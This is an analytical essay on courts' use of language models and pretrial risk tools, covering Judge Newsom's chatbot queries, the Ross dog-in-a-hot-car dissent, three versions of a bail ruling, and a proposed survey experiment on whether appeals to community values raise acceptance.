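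Newsom could have checked whether his fellow judges, who also speak ordinary English, agreed. According to another opinion in the same case, five federal appeal courts require something more physical than a pointed gun for physical restraint, and five, including the Eleventh Circuit, do not. It seems unlikely that half of these courts misunderstand ordinary English. The models also agreed less than Newsom's summary suggests. One of Claude's answers listed blocking someone's path as a form of physical restraint, which needs neither contact nor a device.

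Newsom also acknowledges that the training data leave out speech that never reaches the internet, which is a serious gap for groups who write less online. He says it may have been a mistake to ask a model about the trampoline directly instead of asking for a definition, and he wants models to supplement dictionaries without replacing them. Miller's *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025) and Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) both examine his proposal, so lawyers are still considering it.

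Newsom published his questions and all thirty answers, which was a strength of his approach because any reader can see what the models wrote and disagree with his interpretation. But the most he could learn from the answers was how people use a phrase. Whether pointing a gun at a cashier *deserves* a longer sentence is a question about values, and a model's definition of "restrained" doesn't answer it.

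### A dog in a hot car

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), judges on the District of Columbia Court of Appeals disagreed over whether a chatbot could show what is common knowledge. A trial court had convicted a woman of cruelty to animals for leaving her dog in a parked car on a very hot day. The majority overturned the conviction because the prosecution had not produced enough evidence that the dog suffered. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented, arguing that it is common knowledge that such heat harms a dog. To check his view, he asked ChatGPT whether it would be harmful to leave a dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes at 98 degrees Fahrenheit with the windows slightly open, and got a clear yes. When he tried the facts of an earlier case about a dog left out in the cold, ChatGPT answered that it depended on the dog.

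The majority did not accept a chatbot's answer as a good measure of common knowledge. That seems right, because models are trained on veterinary textbooks as well as casual conversation. ChatGPT can probably give the dose of ibuprofen that would poison a small dog, but few people could without looking it up. A model's correct answer shows that the information exists somewhere, but Judge Deahl needed to know whether ordinary jurors already had it.

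The chatbot's answer also raised a problem of fairness to the defendant, because it first appeared on appeal, after the trial at which her lawyer could have questioned an expert about dogs and heat. Judge John Howard, who agreed with the majority, wrote separately about judges' use of AI and raised concerns including privacy, reliability and bias. But Judge Deahl used the chatbot fairly carefully. He stated his own reasoning first, tested it with the chatbot, and asked a second question that could have shown that the model simply calls everything harmful.

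A survey would have been better evidence in both cases. The courts could have asked a few hundred people whether they would leave a dog in a car at that temperature, or whether the cashier was physically restrained, and learned how many disagreed. Chatbots are attractive because they are free and instant, but a court can use one without asking anyone in the community.

### One bail ruling in three versions

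The experience in Pennsylvania and in the two appeal courts suggests that a ruling presented as a judgment on shared values would have to include an accurate account of who made which choices, along with the judge's own reasons. The bail ruling follows in three versions. The score-only version is short.

> Release refused. The pretrial assessment shows a high risk that you will fail to appear.

A technical account would explain the score.

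> The court has refused your release. The county's pretrial tool gave you three points, two for missing a court date last year and one for a pending charge. Of 100 past defendants with three points, 30 missed a court date. The county treats any figure above 20 in 100 as high risk.

The shared-values version below assumes some further facts about the county and the defendant.

> I am refusing release. Of 100 people with a record like yours, 30 missed a court date and 70 came. After public hearings last year, the county board decided that judges should look closely at any case where the risk of a missed date is above 20 in 100. The board accepted that, as a result, some people who would have come back will wait in jail. Three of its nine members voted against. The decision in your case is mine and is not set by the board's line. The tool counts your missed date but doesn't account for the reason.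 You have shown me that you were in hospital that day, so I don't hold the absence against you. But the court wrote to you twice after you went home, and you didn't answer for four months. I considered releasing you with a weekly check-in, but I don't think you would keep to it. If you can show that the letters never reached you, I will look at this again, and you can also appeal.

Nobody has tested these three texts, but earlier experiments bear on most of their parts.

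| Part of the ruling | Evidence that it helps | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The label "high risk" | Readers can tell a high score from a low one | Former jurors who saw only a label badly overestimated the danger |
| The points and what they were for | American readers rated decisions that people could follow as fairer | It explains the score and leaves out why the score justifies jail |
| "30 missed a court date and 70 came" | It states both halves of the figure | Statistics about other people were the least successful explanation for an AI's hiring advice |
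| The board's vote and its reasons | Philosophers argue that people are owed a justification | No experiment has tested it, and in Germany even an empty reference to regulations raised ratings |
| The admission that three members disagreed | Even-handed judgments seemed slightly fairer to readers | They did not increase belief in the legitimacy of courts |
| The hospital and the unanswered letters | Reasons about the applicant's own case had the largest effect in the German letters | The facts there were simple, and bail is contested |
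| The offer to look again | It tells the defendant which evidence would matter | It may lead to more appeals, which some courts would count as a failure |

The evidence is strongest for the paragraph about the hospital and the letters, which has little to do with shared values. A judge could write it without mentioning the county board or using any tool. If people preferred the third version to the second, the personal reasons might explain the whole difference.

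The third version's length could also count against it, as may have happened with the university letter in the German study. A court could put the paragraph about the board on a standard sheet and hand it out before the hearing, so that the ruling contained only what the judge had decided about this person.

The third version also makes it harder for the judge to refuse release without thinking. The score-only version takes a few seconds to write and could be used for any defendant with three points. To write the third, the judge has to ask what happened after the hospital stay. If the defendant telephoned the court the next day, the ruling no longer holds and the defendant should probably go free. This works only if judges write the second paragraph themselves. A language model could produce a plausible one for every case, and people reading a single ruling would probably not notice.

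### Whose values are they?

Even a ruling that describes the county's choices accurately can give them too much credit, because nobody voted on how the tool's data was collected. Cambridge University Press' *When Justice Becomes Code* notes that algorithms trained on biased legal records can reproduce the bias. Suppose 20 of every 100 young people in each of two neighbourhoods carry drugs, but the police search half of the young people in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. Of every 100 young people, they will find 10 with drugs in the first neighbourhood and 5 in the second. A pending charge adds a point to the score, so the tool will rate more people in the first neighbourhood as risky, although people in both carry drugs at the same rate. A judge who called the score an expression of the community's values would be attributing to the community a decision about patrols that the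 county board may never have discussed.

A good public process could find this problem and drop the factor or change its weight, which is a reason to have one. But somebody has to raise the problem, and the people best placed to do so are those the police search most often. They may also be the least likely to have time to attend a public hearing.

Another objection is that a frequency alone can't justify a decision. That 30 in 100 people missed court doesn't show that the county should jail anyone. Newsom's method has the same gap when a judge uses a model to find out what people think is right, since even a perfect report of common opinion could reflect a common prejudice. This objection defeats the score-only ruling. It is less damaging to the shared-values version, which presents the frequency as a fact and gives the reason separately. A town can reasonably use accident statistics to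 set a speed limit of 20 miles an hour near a school, as long as it can also explain why children's safety matters more than drivers' time. Similarly, a court would need to explain publicly why a missed court date is bad enough to justify jailing people who would have come back. The third ruling mentions only that the board accepted jailing some of these people, so it would need another sentence to meet the objection fully.

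People disagree about explanations that appeal to shared values, and the word "our" can hide that disagreement. *American Public's Attitudes over How Judges Use Legal Principles to Make Decisions* found that Americans of all political views strongly support some well-established legal principles, but that liberals and conservatives differ sharply over more controversial ones. In its survey experiment, people supported a Supreme Court decision more when they agreed with the kind of reasoning in the opinion, and less when they disagreed. An appeal to shared values should therefore work best where people already share them, as in the idea that a judge must listen to both sides. It might put off as many readers as it wins over when the question is how many people to jail to prevent one missed court date. Earlier experiments also found that reactions to algorithms in court differ by race and politics.

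People may respond to the language of values without considering what it means in practice. *Most Americans don't actually understand the judicial philosophies they endorse* (Dolan, 2026) describes research suggesting that people prefer some judicial philosophies to others, such as originalism, which reads the US Constitution by its original meaning, but struggle to apply them consistently to legal questions. The philosophies seem to act as symbolic labels. The phrase "in keeping with our community's values" could easily work the same way, raising approval among people who could not say which value had decided the case.

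Dworkin's theory offers a partial answer to this objection, because members of a community of principle can disagree about what fairness requires while accepting that the answer must be a principle that applies to everybody. A court can reflect this by reporting the vote, stating the losing side's strongest argument, and writing "the county board decided" instead of "we believe". That wording is less stirring, but a defendant who thinks the board was wrong can accept it as accurate.

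Participation can also be token. Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, argues that judicial power demands high standards of meaningful participation and of opportunities to contest decisions, and that AI therefore can't fully solve the courts' present crises of efficiency and public criticism. A county could hold a hearing after it had signed the contract for the tool and change nothing in response. Its judges could still truthfully write "after public hearings" in every ruling, which would be a form of human-washing that uses the public instead of a judge.

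Four questions would help distinguish real participation from token participation. Could the participants have rejected the tool? Did they see how many people would be jailed by mistake at each cut-off? Did anything change because of what they said? Can they reopen the matter when new figures arrive? Pennsylvania does fairly well on whether anything changed and badly on whether participants could have rejected the tool.

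The tool may also change the values it is supposed to express. Re and Solow-Niederman argue that AI in the courts will encourage a shift from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, towards "codified justice", helped by its efficiency and its appearance of impartiality. If a county chose a cut-off of 20 in 100 after a hard argument, its judges and voters ten years later might never have known another cut-off and might think 20 in 100 is simply what "high risk" means. A survey would then find strong support for the cut-off, but the tool would have produced part of that support. An expiry date that required the board to debate the cut-off and vote again every few years would reduce this danger.

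### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment seems to test whether people accept a model-based ruling more readily when a court presents it as an application of the community's choices. The survey experiment on legal principles comes closest, but it concerned the Supreme Court's reasoning and involved no model.

A good test would have to separate the effect of the community's choices from the effect of the judge's personal reasons. Participants could read a bail ruling with the paragraph about the county board, with the paragraph about the hospital and the letters, with both, or with neither. Every version would include the score and the points, so any difference in their responses would come from the added paragraphs.

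The ruling would also have to come from one of two counties, and each participant would read a short news report on how that county adopted its tool. In one county, hearings came before the purchase, and the board lowered the weight of a missed court date because of what residents said. In the other, hearings came after the purchase and changed nothing. The sentence "After public hearings last year, the county board decided" would be true of both counties, but only the first would deserve much credit for it.

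This gives eight combinations. The most important question is whether the paragraph about the board raises acceptance more in the county with real participation than in the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between the two increases, researchers would need about 700 readers for each combination, or 5,600 in all. That is fewer than the 7,651 participants in the recent experiments on hybrid courts.

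Besides rating fairness, participants should say who chose the cut-off, how many of 100 similar defendants came back to court, and what evidence might change the judge's mind. The sample should include people who have been defendants, and enough Black and White participants and enough liberals and conservatives to compare their reactions. Some participants should read that the judge released the defendant, to check whether people value the explanation or just the result.

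If the paragraph about the board raised acceptance equally in both counties, its effect would not depend on whether the public had really participated, and a court could not fairly cite higher approval as evidence that the public had endorsed its tool. If acceptance rose only where the participation was real, readers would be responding to relevant information. Acceptance might also fall in both counties because readers dislike politicians setting the terms of a judge's decision. In that case, an honest court would still have to say who set the cut-off, and would have to find another way to keep the public's trust.
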